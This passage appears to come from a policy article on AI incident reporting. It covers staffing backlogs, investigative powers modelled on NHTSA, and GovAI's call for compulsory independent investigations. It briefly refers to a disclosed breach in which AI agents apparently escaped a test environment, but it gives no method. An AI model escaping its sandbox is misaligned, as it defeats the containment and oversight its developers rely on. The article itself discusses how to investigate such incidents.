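Filing deadlines cannot prevent delays caused by understaffing at the authority that receives the reports. Suppose an authority receives 100 reports a week, takes an hour to read each, and spends 80 hours investigating each of five. That is 500 hours of work a week, but ten investigators working 40 hours each can do only 400. The backlog grows by 100 hours a week and reaches 5,200 hours after a year, when a new report waits 13 weeks if staff take cases in order. Three more investigators would have prevented the backlog. Taking the most serious cases first shortens the wait for those cases, but minor reports that could reveal a pattern then wait even longer.

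The authority also needs the power to ask questions. NHTSA can order a company to answer specific questions and can refer it to the Justice Department if it doesn't respond fully and truthfully. Because reports under the state AI laws can be brief, Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers and the authority to write detailed rules. They list what nobody outside OpenAI knew a week after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Some answers came in August because OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators in, which a less cooperative company could have refused to do.

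GovAI would make independent investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also require developers to plan how to fix the failure, and have someone check that they fixed it. In Austin, the school district did this checking itself, using its bus cameras.
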